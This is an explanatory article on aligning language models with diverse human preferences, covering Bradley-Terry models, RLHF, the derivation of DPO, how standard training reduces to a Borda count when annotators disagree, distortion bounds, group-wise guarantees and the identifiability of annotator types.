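# Modelling diverse human preferences in language model alignment without a reward model

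## How language models are trained on human comparisons

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to make it an assistant. In one round of this further training, people read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and the model is trained to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. The usual methods assume that all these people judge answers by the same standard. Newer research drops that assumption and models differences in what people want. Much of it also tries to avoid using the separate scoring model that the older methods rely on.

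The order of training stages is now fairly settled. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages, lists pretraining on raw text, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations of good answers, then preference tuning on comparisons, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of the later stages by comparing how two models continue the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pretraining, continues with George W. Bush and then drifts into governors, gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. According to Lambert, preference tuning largely changes style, meaning tone, warmth, length and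 format. Developers ask people to judge style because it has no single correct answer, and people differ in what they prefer.

### What a preference dataset contains

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, the response an annotator preferred, y_w (w for "winner"), and the response the annotator rejected, y_l. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) adds a fourth entry, h, for the human who made the choice. The model itself usually generates the responses, after supervised fine-tuning.

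*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built such a dataset for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts, most of which were ranked by only one contractor each to save money. When contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time.

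Comparison datasets often leave out which annotator made each choice. *MixDPO* (2026), which presents a method for diverse preferences, notes that Anthropic HH, a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and safety, draws on about 115 annotators but does not disclose who made which choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, recorded 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and linked every rating to a pseudonymous person with a detailed profile. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100, so PRISM also records how much better one response seemed than another.

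Training rarely uses the strength of a person's preference, even when it has been recorded. Anthropic's early interface, for instance, had an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. But in *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his book, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on them.

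### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from choices, a method needs some assumption about how choices arise. The standard one dates from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is, and the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

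Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose one answer has reward 2 and the other has reward 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the first answer is preferred with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The unit of reward is defined only by the randomness of people's choices, and a gap of 1 means that they pick the better answer 73% of the time. The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings of three or more responses. Each response takes first place with probability proportional to exp(r), and the same rule then fills each later place from the responses that remain.

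### The two-stage method

In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a reward model on human comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The judge is the reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually make it from a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that produces a score in place of a next word. They then adjust it to minimise

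−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the dataset. If the network currently scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, this loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the scores towards whatever gaps make the recorded choices most probable.

In the second stage the language model becomes a policy, written π(y|x): a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

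average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself generates. The reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood before preference training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses, which is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of leaving the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it saw in training, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

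Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with this method, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the method is laborious, because the developer has to train a second large network and generate fresh text from the policy throughout reinforcement learning, which is prone to instability.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

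Rafailov and colleagues showed that training directly on the comparisons with a single loss can reach the same optimum. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from a short derivation. The prompt x is fixed throughout, so we omit it from the notation.

Start with the policy that the second stage is looking for. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and serves only to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Put this expression for r into the penalised objective, and the objective turns into

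β·log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Take two answers that the reference policy makes equally probable, with rewards 2 and 1 as before. If β is 0.5, the optimal policy makes the better answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. If β is 0.1 the factor is exp(10), about 22,000. (The probability of a whole response is a product over all its words, so ratios of this size are less outlandish than they look.)

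This formula alone is of little practical use, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. But Bradley-Terry needs only reward gaps, and in a gap the term β·log Z appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β·log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β·log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))

The right-hand side depends only on probabilities that a language model can compute. In the example with β = 0.5, the log of 7.4 is about 2, half of that is 1, and σ(1) is 73%, the same probability the rewards started from.

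What remains is to put this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace the unknown π* with the policy π in training, and ask which π makes the recorded choices most probable. That gives the DPO loss, again averaged over the dataset:

−log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) is the loss used to train a reward model, with log probability ratios in place of the reward scores. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy orders badly. The weight is about 0.05 for a pair in the right order by a gap of 3, and about 0.95 for a pair in the wrong order by the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

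### The reward that stays behind

DPO removes the scoring network and the reinforcement learning but keeps a reward. The quantity β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), called the implicit reward, takes the place of r, and anyone with the two policies can compute it for any response. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, this substitution loses no generality. For every reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and this difference affects neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The phrase "without a reward model" can mean more than one thing, and for DPO it means without a separate reward model.

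Methods that fit a policy to preference data in one step, such as DPO, are called direct alignment methods. They have not replaced the older approach of training a reward model first. *WildTrace* (2026) lists DPO, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as a usual part of current training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, keeps the reward model for open-ended quality because the reward model scores responses the policy produces during training, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

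When people disagree, the choice between the two routes matters less than one might expect, because both start from the same formula for human choice and the problem comes from that formula.

### One reward function for everyone

The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response, but not on the person judging. Under the formula, two annotators can therefore disagree about the same pair only by chance. If the two responses' rewards differ by 1, for example, each annotator has a 27% chance of choosing the one with the lower reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call the assumption that everyone shares one reward function the preference homogeneity assumption. Preferences are heterogeneous when different people have different reward functions.

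Chance is a poor explanation for much of the disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets, leaving aside ties and slight preferences. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. The researchers labelled small samples of the divergent pairs by hand to find out why. In one pair, annotators chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or forgive, were a factor in only 14% and 24%, respectively. The exact figures deserve little weight because the samples were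 small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the labels, but differences in taste were clearly more common than errors.

The necklace question also illustrates three things that all look like disagreement in the data. Ann and Ben disagree in direction. Ann wants the short answer and Ben wants the long one, so their reward gaps have opposite signs. Ann and Carla disagree in strength. Both want the short answer, but Ann finds long answers maddening while Carla barely minds them, so their gaps have the same sign but different sizes. Dan's choice is a random error. On most days he would pick the short answer, but he misreads it once and picks the long one, so this choice doesn't reflect what he usually wants.

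A Bradley-Terry model with one reward function represents all of this as a single reward gap per pair. The model measures reward relative to the randomness in people's choices, so a weak preference and an erratic annotator both produce a win rate near one half. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the corresponding point about DPO, which uses one noise scale for all comparisons and does not explicitly account for preference strength. The cases also can't be told apart just by looking at the data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split of anonymous votes is consistent with a population in which everyone chooses at random, one divided into two firm camps, and one that has no preference but was required to choose. A developer would want to respond differently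 to each.

### Annotator types

Fitting a separate reward function for each person would require far more data per person than anyone collects. The common compromise is to divide people into annotator types, where people of the same type share one reward function and different types may have different ones. For example, readers who want brief answers could be one type and readers who want thorough answers another. A type is observed if the dataset records it, such as through a survey question about preferred length, and hidden if it could only be inferred from people's choices.

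When a population contains several types of people, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers y₁ to y₂ is an average of the types' Bradley-Terry probabilities, weighted by each type's share of the population. Suppose 60% of people are thorough readers who favour the long necklace answer by a reward gap of 2, and 40% are brief readers who favour the short one by the same gap. The long answer then wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58% of comparisons. A single reward function fitted to those votes gives the long answer an advantage of 0.31, a preference that nobody in the population holds. For one pair of answers, the fitted function still reproduces the votes, but Shirali and colleagues prove that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry types produce choices that no single Bradley-Terry model can match.

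The consequences can be worse than blandness, because training can favour a response with a lower average reward. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer response y₂, giving it a reward of 1 against 0.5 for y₁. The remaining 10% find y₂ offensive and give it −10 against 0.5. The average reward is 0.5 for y₁ and −0.1 for y₂, yet y₂ wins 56% of the comparisons, and training on them makes it more probable. The logistic function flattens out at large reward gaps, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes the result. If the minority's gap were 4 instead of 10.5, y₂'s share of wins would change by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Comparing the averages assumes that a unit of reward means the same for both groups, which is a moral assumption as much as a statistical one. The summary of *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on this distortion, describes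 the standard approach as giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

In this example, the developer got majority rule without deliberately choosing it, by using a loss that counts every comparison equally. For standard training, the resulting rule for settling conflicts between people is close to a voting method known as the Borda count. Ouyang and colleagues noted early on that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who instructed them. They suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, one might want to give that group's judgements more weight. A developer can't do this directly if the dataset doesn't record who made each judgement.

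## What standard training learns when people disagree

When people disagree, standard training ranks each response by how often it wins comparisons, not by the average of people's rewards. This ranking can change with the mix of responses in the dataset even if nobody's preferences change. In theory, the harm from this can be anywhere from slight to enormous. The most recent results suggest that it stays moderate when the compared responses come from the same model that preference training starts from.

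### Why a single Bradley-Terry model can't match a mixture

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common annotator types, A and B, who assign these rewards to three responses:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Type A picks y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(5), or 99.3%, and type B does so with probability σ(−6), or 0.2%. Across the population, y₁ therefore wins 49.8% of these comparisons. But a person whose rewards were the averages in the bottom row would pick y₁ with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. Because the logistic function is curved, the average of σ(5) and σ(−6) is not σ of the average of 5 and −6.

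A single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the votes on one pair of responses, but with three responses, the reward gaps for two pairs determine the gap for the third. In this population y₁ beats y₃ 57.5% of the time, which takes a reward gap of 0.30, and y₂ beats y₃ 52.0% of the time, which takes a gap of 0.08. The gap between y₁ and y₂ must then be 0.22, which implies that y₁ wins 55.5% of their comparisons, but it actually wins 49.8%. No set of three rewards matches all three win rates, so the fitted rewards can only approximate them.

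### Training ranks responses by Borda count

The loss function determines the compromise. Suppose that a developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution D, collects unlimited comparisons, and lets the reward function take any values at all. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each reward r(y) is zero, which works out to

Σ D(y′) · P(y beats y′) = Σ D(y′) · σ(r(y) − r(y′))

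where both sums run over all responses y′. The left-hand side is the Borda count of y: the average chance that y beats an alternative drawn from the dataset, over all annotators. The right-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y, and it rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda count therefore always gets a higher fitted reward. The name comes from a voting method in which a candidate earns a point whenever a voter ranks it above a rival.

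Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for reward models, assuming all pairs of responses are equally likely to come up. Shirali and colleagues extended it to DPO and to any distribution D. DPO therefore gives the largest increases in probability, relative to the reference policy, to the responses with the highest Borda counts. Switching to another direct alignment method may not help, since identity preference optimisation, for instance, explicitly optimises the Borda count. More data doesn't help either, because the Bradley-Terry fit approaches the Borda ranking even with infinitely many comparisons (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026).

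The result applies to any "hidden context", which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Anthropic HH combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, so a reward model trained on all of them averages over the two criteria. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a college admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer ones badly.

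Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wants y₁ to finish ahead of y₂ can vote for y₃ whenever it is compared with y₂, even if she prefers y₂. Each such vote lowers y₂'s Borda count without changing y₁'s.

### How the mix of responses can change the winner

In the example above, y₂ has the highest average reward. Suppose that y₁ and y₂ appear equally often in the dataset and y₃ has a share of 0.02. Then y₂ has a Borda count of 50.14% and y₁ has 50.05%, so DPO ranks y₂ first. If the share of y₃ rises to 0.04, y₁ moves ahead, by 50.20% to 50.18%, even though the preferences of the two types have not changed. This happens because y₁ does better against y₃ than y₂ does, so additional comparisons with y₃ raise y₁'s Borda count more than y₂'s.

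These are near ties, so a policy trained on either dataset would treat y₁ and y₂ almost alike. The gap grows as y₃ becomes more common. When all three responses appear equally often, y₁ leads by 52.4% to 50.7%, although y₂ still narrowly beats both of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of how voting theory applies to machine learning, lists among the known faults of Borda count that it can rank another option above one that would win every head-to-head comparison.

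Shirali and colleagues show two more ways to change the winner. One is to add a response that nobody likes best. With only y₁ and y₂ in the dataset, y₂ has the higher Borda count. If the developer adds a response that both types give a reward of 2, and all three appear equally often, y₁ leads 62% to 55%. The other way is to change how noisy people's choices are. In the original example with equal shares, halving every reward gap puts y₂ back in first place. Neither change affects which of y₁ and y₂ has the higher average reward.

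### How middling answers win

In the second example, three equally common types of people prefer summaries of different lengths. Type A gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Type B gives a short summary 4, a medium one 1 and a long one 0. Type C gives a medium summary 1 and the other two 0. The average reward is 1.33 for both long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones.

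Medium nevertheless has the highest Borda count, because in each comparison two types' mild preference for it slightly outweighs the third type's strong preference against it. Types B and C each pick it over a long summary 73% of the time, and type A picks it 5% of the time, so it wins 50.3% overall. By symmetry, it also wins 50.3% against a short summary.

Here a single Bradley-Terry model fits all the win rates perfectly by giving medium an advantage of 0.013 and treating long and short as equal. A developer who checked how well the model predicted people's votes would find nothing wrong. But if the reference policy makes all three lengths equally probable and β is 0.1, DPO makes a medium summary about 1.14 times as probable as a long or short one, whereas training on the average reward with the same β would make long and short summaries each about 28 times as probable as medium ones.

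Some developers might be content with the DPO policy, since medium is the only length that every type gives a reward above zero. Calling the outcome a mistake assumes that average reward is the right goal.

Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained policies in a simulation. They arranged 40 responses in a circle and created three equally common types of people. One type's favourite response was at a central point, and the other two types' favourites were ten steps to either side of it. The average reward was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO produced a policy that preferred responses near the centre. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this may partly explain why chatbots can sound like a safe average of everyone, which people might otherwise attribute to safety training alone.

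### A test on survey questions

Shirali and colleagues used opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center to test whether real disagreements make Borda rankings unstable. They treated the answer options to each question as the competing responses and groups of respondents as the annotator types. They inferred each group's rewards from how often its members chose each option, and could then calculate the Borda ranking for any mix of options.

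For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The groups were Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. When all four options appear equally often, the third option has the highest Borda count, although each group ranks it second or third. The fourth option, which Republicans like best, has the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each option appears also changes the Borda winner.

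The researchers chose that question as an illustration, but they also analysed all 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. For 306 of them, or 20%, some change in the mix of options alters the Borda ranking, and for 136 it alters the top choice. In half of the 306 cases, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from equal shares is enough to change the ranking. This distance is the amount of probability that shifts from some options to others. With four options, a shift of 0.23 could mean one option's share rises from 25% to 48% while another's falls from 25% to 2%. Datasets of model responses could easily be at least that uneven, since a model produces some kinds of answer far more often than others.

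For the other 80% of questions, the ranking stays the same whatever the mix. The test shows that ordinary preferences can produce the instability, but it is limited evidence about chatbots because survey options are not chatbot responses and political groups only roughly represent annotator types.

### Measuring the loss

A wrong ranking may cost people a lot or very little. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost with a concept from the study of voting. In their model, each person assigns each response a utility u between 0 and 1, and picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

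σ(κ · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)))

The number κ describes how reliably people's choices follow their utilities, and it is the same for everyone. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.) If people choose the best possible response over the worst possible one 99% of the time, κ is about 4.6.

The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. The best achievable average utility is the highest that any policy within the same distance of the reference policy can reach. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves this best, and a method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of it.

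Dividing the rewards of types A and B by 9 puts them on this scale, with κ = 9. Choosing y₁ instead of y₂ then lowers average utility from 0.56 to 0.50, a ratio of 1.11. A mistake about the ranking can therefore reduce average utility only slightly, and distortion describes how large the loss can get.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

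(κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

which is 2.34 when κ is 4.6 and close to κ/2 when κ is large. To see why, take κ = 4.6 and a large set of responses, one of which is special. About 19% of people give the special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 81% give it 0 and everything else 0.1. When the special response meets any other, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority picks it 39% of the time, which comes to exactly 50% overall. Every comparison in the dataset is thus a coin flip, and nothing in it indicates which response is special. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, a ratio of 2.3. A developer would need to know more about the annotators than their anonymous votes.

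One method achieves this minimum. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, and it works from win rates between pairs without giving each response a score of its own. The proof is short. Let L be the slope of the logistic function at zero, which is 1/4, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and κ. For any two policies, the chance that the first one's response wins satisfies

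P(first beats second) − 1/2 ≤ κ · (L · U(first) − ℓ · U(second))

where U is the average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best policy's utility is at most L/ℓ times that of the Nash policy. The ratio L/ℓ equals the unavoidable distortion given above. It measures how curved the logistic function is, so the loss has the same origin as the failure of Bradley-Terry models to match mixtures.

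### When the loss becomes large

For RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, the results depend heavily on whether training limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. With no limit, the policy always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion is then at least about κ when κ is large, and at most the square of the unavoidable distortion. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reduce the upper bound to twice the unavoidable distortion when every pair of responses is compared equally often. When κ is 10, that lowers the bound from 25 to 10. They also find that rules that use only people's first choices do much worse. For example, picking the response that the most people rank first can produce distortion that grows exponentially with κ if there are enough responses to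 choose from.

With a limit on leaving the reference policy, RLHF and DPO can have exponentially large distortion too. Gölz and colleagues prove it with a construction like the following one, in which κ is 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c:

- Nearly everyone gives c a utility of 1, a a utility of 0.1 and b a utility of 0.
- The remaining 0.03% of people give b a utility of 1 and the others 0.
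- In the dataset, c appears about 22,000 times as often as either a or b.

Almost all the data on a and b comes from their comparisons with c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins 0.035% of the time because a few people strongly prefer it, while a wins only 0.027%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a. This matters only if the policy cannot move to c. Suppose that the reference policy splits its probability between a and b and almost never produces c, and that the limit is too tight for c to become common. Training then moves the policy to b, which has an average utility of 0.0003, less than a three-hundredth of the 0.1 that moving to a would have given.

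The construction is much less dramatic when people's choices are noisier. With κ at 4.6, it costs roughly a factor of five.

The loss has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, that is, if one affects which other response appears. Gölz and colleagues see a risk of this in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

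The exponential loss depends on a dataset full of a response that the reference policy hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the dataset and the reference policy match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers that question for RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates extreme rewards before reinforcement learning. It measures the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the log ratio of a response's probability in the dataset to its probability under the reference policy. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows in proportion to κ · B, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the dataset and the reference policy match, it is proportional to κ, which is the best possible up to a constant.

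The loss is proportional to B in this range, so it can be exponential in κ only if B is too. But B is already a logarithm. In its plain-language summary, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

| Method | How the compared responses are drawn | Limit on leaving the reference policy | Worst-case distortion for large κ |
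|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | Any | With or without | At least about κ/2 |
| Nash learning | Any | With or without | About κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Independently, all equally often | None | About κ |
| RLHF and DPO | Independently, from a distribution unlike the reference policy | Yes | Can be exponential in κ |
| RLHF and DPO | In dependent pairs | Yes | No upper bound |
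| RLHF with clipped rewards | Independently, from the reference policy | Yes | Proportional to κ |

The pessimistic and optimistic results for RLHF are therefore compatible, and they differ mostly because of where the dataset comes from. A developer is close to the favourable case when people compare the reference policy's own responses, but may be further from it when training on a public dataset such as PRISM, whose responses come from 21 different models. The guarantee from Oko and colleagues also doesn't automatically extend to DPO, because DPO has no separate reward to clip before it trains the policy.

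### Guarantees for groups

All these bounds concern the average over the whole population, which can be high even when one group fares badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) obtains bounds for many groups at once by dropping the assumption that everyone receives the same policy. Its algorithm, GLHF, takes a list of groups specified in advance. The groups may overlap, so one person could be both a parent and a coffee expert.

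GLHF keeps a separate policy for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of her groups' policies. After each comparison by a user, it updates the policies and weights of all her groups. With enough comparisons, the distortion within every group, relative to the best single policy for that group, is at most the unavoidable amount. The number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. The guarantee improves when members of a group want similar things. If they share a favourite response and the policy is free to move to it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

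Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a tasting survey in which 3,369 people rated four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured the results on people whose data they had held back. Across six overlapping groups, the distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12. Nash learning raised the population's average utility above the random level but lowered it for several groups.

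In a second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages, educations and tastes, and rated six answers, two of them factually wrong, to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 when answers were picked at random. Both experiments involved choosing from a short, fixed list, which is far simpler than training a language model. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement, after looking at some of the data. In both experiments, GLHF had access to each person's group memberships during and after training.

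## What comparisons can reveal about different kinds of people

A developer who lacks the group memberships that GLHF relies on has to infer hidden types from people's choices. One comparison between two responses per person can't always reveal the types, however many people take part, but one choice among three responses can if people's rewards depend on features that many responses share. A second label from the same person, or a record of how long each choice took, reveals less than the full set of types but may be enough to improve training.

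### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters uniquely. For a mixture model, the parameters are each type's rewards and its share of the population. Write P_θ for the distribution of choices that parameters θ produce. The model is identifiable if P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as swapping the names of two types or adding a constant to all of one type's rewards. If two mixtures differ in any other way but produce the same distribution, no algorithm can determine from the choices which mixture produced them.

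An identifiable model may still need more data than anyone could collect. Generic identifiability is a weaker property that allows identifiability to fail for some parameter values, as long as those values have measure zero, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Parameters picked at random would almost never be among them.

### One comparison per person

Chidambaram and colleagues study the case in which each person makes a single comparison and the number of people is unlimited. They assume that rewards are linear in known features:

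r(x, y) = w · ψ(x, y)

Here ψ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the response, such as its relevance, informativeness and style, and w is a list of weights for how much a person cares about each. The population is a distribution over w, and the question is whether people's choices determine that distribution.

They don't, and the proof takes one line. Let half the people have weights w and the other half −w, and let d be the difference between the features of two responses. The share of people who pick the first response is

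½ · σ(w · d) + ½ · σ(−w · d) = ½

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair of responses and every w. Two camps that want opposite things therefore produce the same data as a population that doesn't care, and asking about other pairs doesn't help.

The camps don't have to be equal in size. Suppose 60% of the people answering the necklace question are thorough readers with a reward gap of t, and 40% are brief readers with a gap of −t. The long answer then wins 0.6σ(t) + 0.4σ(−t) of the comparisons, which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2σ(t). A population with 20% thorough readers and 80% who are indifferent to length gives the same win rate for every t. But writing long answers for everyone would annoy 40% of the first population and nobody in the second.

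These examples rely on people who are exact mirror images of each other. If a developer is willing to assume that there are only two types, such cases are rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types is generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise comparisons of at least five shared items, even if the rewards of the items have no structure at all. Counting suggests why it takes five. Five items give ten win rates, and there are nine unknowns: four reward gaps for each type and one population share. Four items give six win rates for seven unknowns. (The count alone proves nothing, and the actual proof uses algebraic geometry.)

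Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient however large the dataset is. This is right if the population can have any distribution of preferences, since a broad spread of tastes will usually include many near-opposites, but it is too strong for a population with two types. Even then, a population close to one of the exceptions produces win rates close to those of a quite different population, so telling the two populations apart could take an enormous number of people. Zhang and colleagues' result also requires many people to compare the same five responses, whereas most prompts in the InstructGPT dataset went to a single contractor.

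### One choice among three

Suppose instead that each person sees a long, a medium and a short answer and picks a favourite. Half the people give them rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half −2, 0 and 2. If people compared only two of the answers, they would split evenly, whichever two they saw. But only 11.7% of people pick the medium answer from the three, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. With rewards half as large, the figure would be 24.5%. Adding a third option can therefore show both that people disagree and how strongly.

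Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 paper by Fox and colleagues on the econometrics of consumer choice. It says that one choice per person determines the whole distribution of w, with no assumption about its shape or the number of types, under four conditions:

- **Extreme preferences are rare enough.** The averages of the powers of the size of w must be finite and must not grow too fast, so that together they determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
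- **The features vary freely.** The responses must differ in every feature independently, including by small amounts around a common baseline. If every warm answer in the dataset were also long, nobody could tell a taste for warmth from a taste for length.
- **What people see doesn't depend on their type.** The condition fails if people write their own prompts and different types ask about different things.
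- **Each person chooses among at least three responses.**

An example shows why the second condition involves small differences. Suppose three responses have values δ, 0 and −δ on a single feature. When δ is small, the middle response's share of choices is approximately 1/3 − δ²·E[w²]/9, where E[w²] is the average of people's squared weights. If people compare only the first two responses, the first one's share is approximately 1/2 + δ·E[w]/4. The next term involves the average cubed weight, since even powers of δ don't appear in the expansion because σ(z) − ½ changes sign when z does. Two-way choices therefore give information about the average weight but not about how widely the weights spread around it.

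Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated people, some with exactly opposite personalities. Policies fitted to three-way choices matched the opposed pair somewhat better than policies fitted to two-way choices. The theorem is harder to apply to a language model because it assumes that the features are known in advance and that rewards are linear in them. The researchers do not settle whether it extends to other kinds of reward.

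### Many comparisons from each person

Another way to separate mirror images is to ask each person more questions. If p is the chance that a particular person prefers the first response, the Bradley-Terry model gives

w · d = log(p / (1 − p))

which is a linear equation in that person's weights. With as many equations as there are features, and feature differences that point in independent directions, the equations have a single solution.

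The number of questions each person must answer grows with the number of features. This might be manageable for three features, but the final layer of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B takes 4,096 numbers as input, and PRISM contains about five conversations per participant. The equations also use probabilities, but a single answer gives only a yes or a no, so a person would have to make many similar choices to estimate the probability in each equation.

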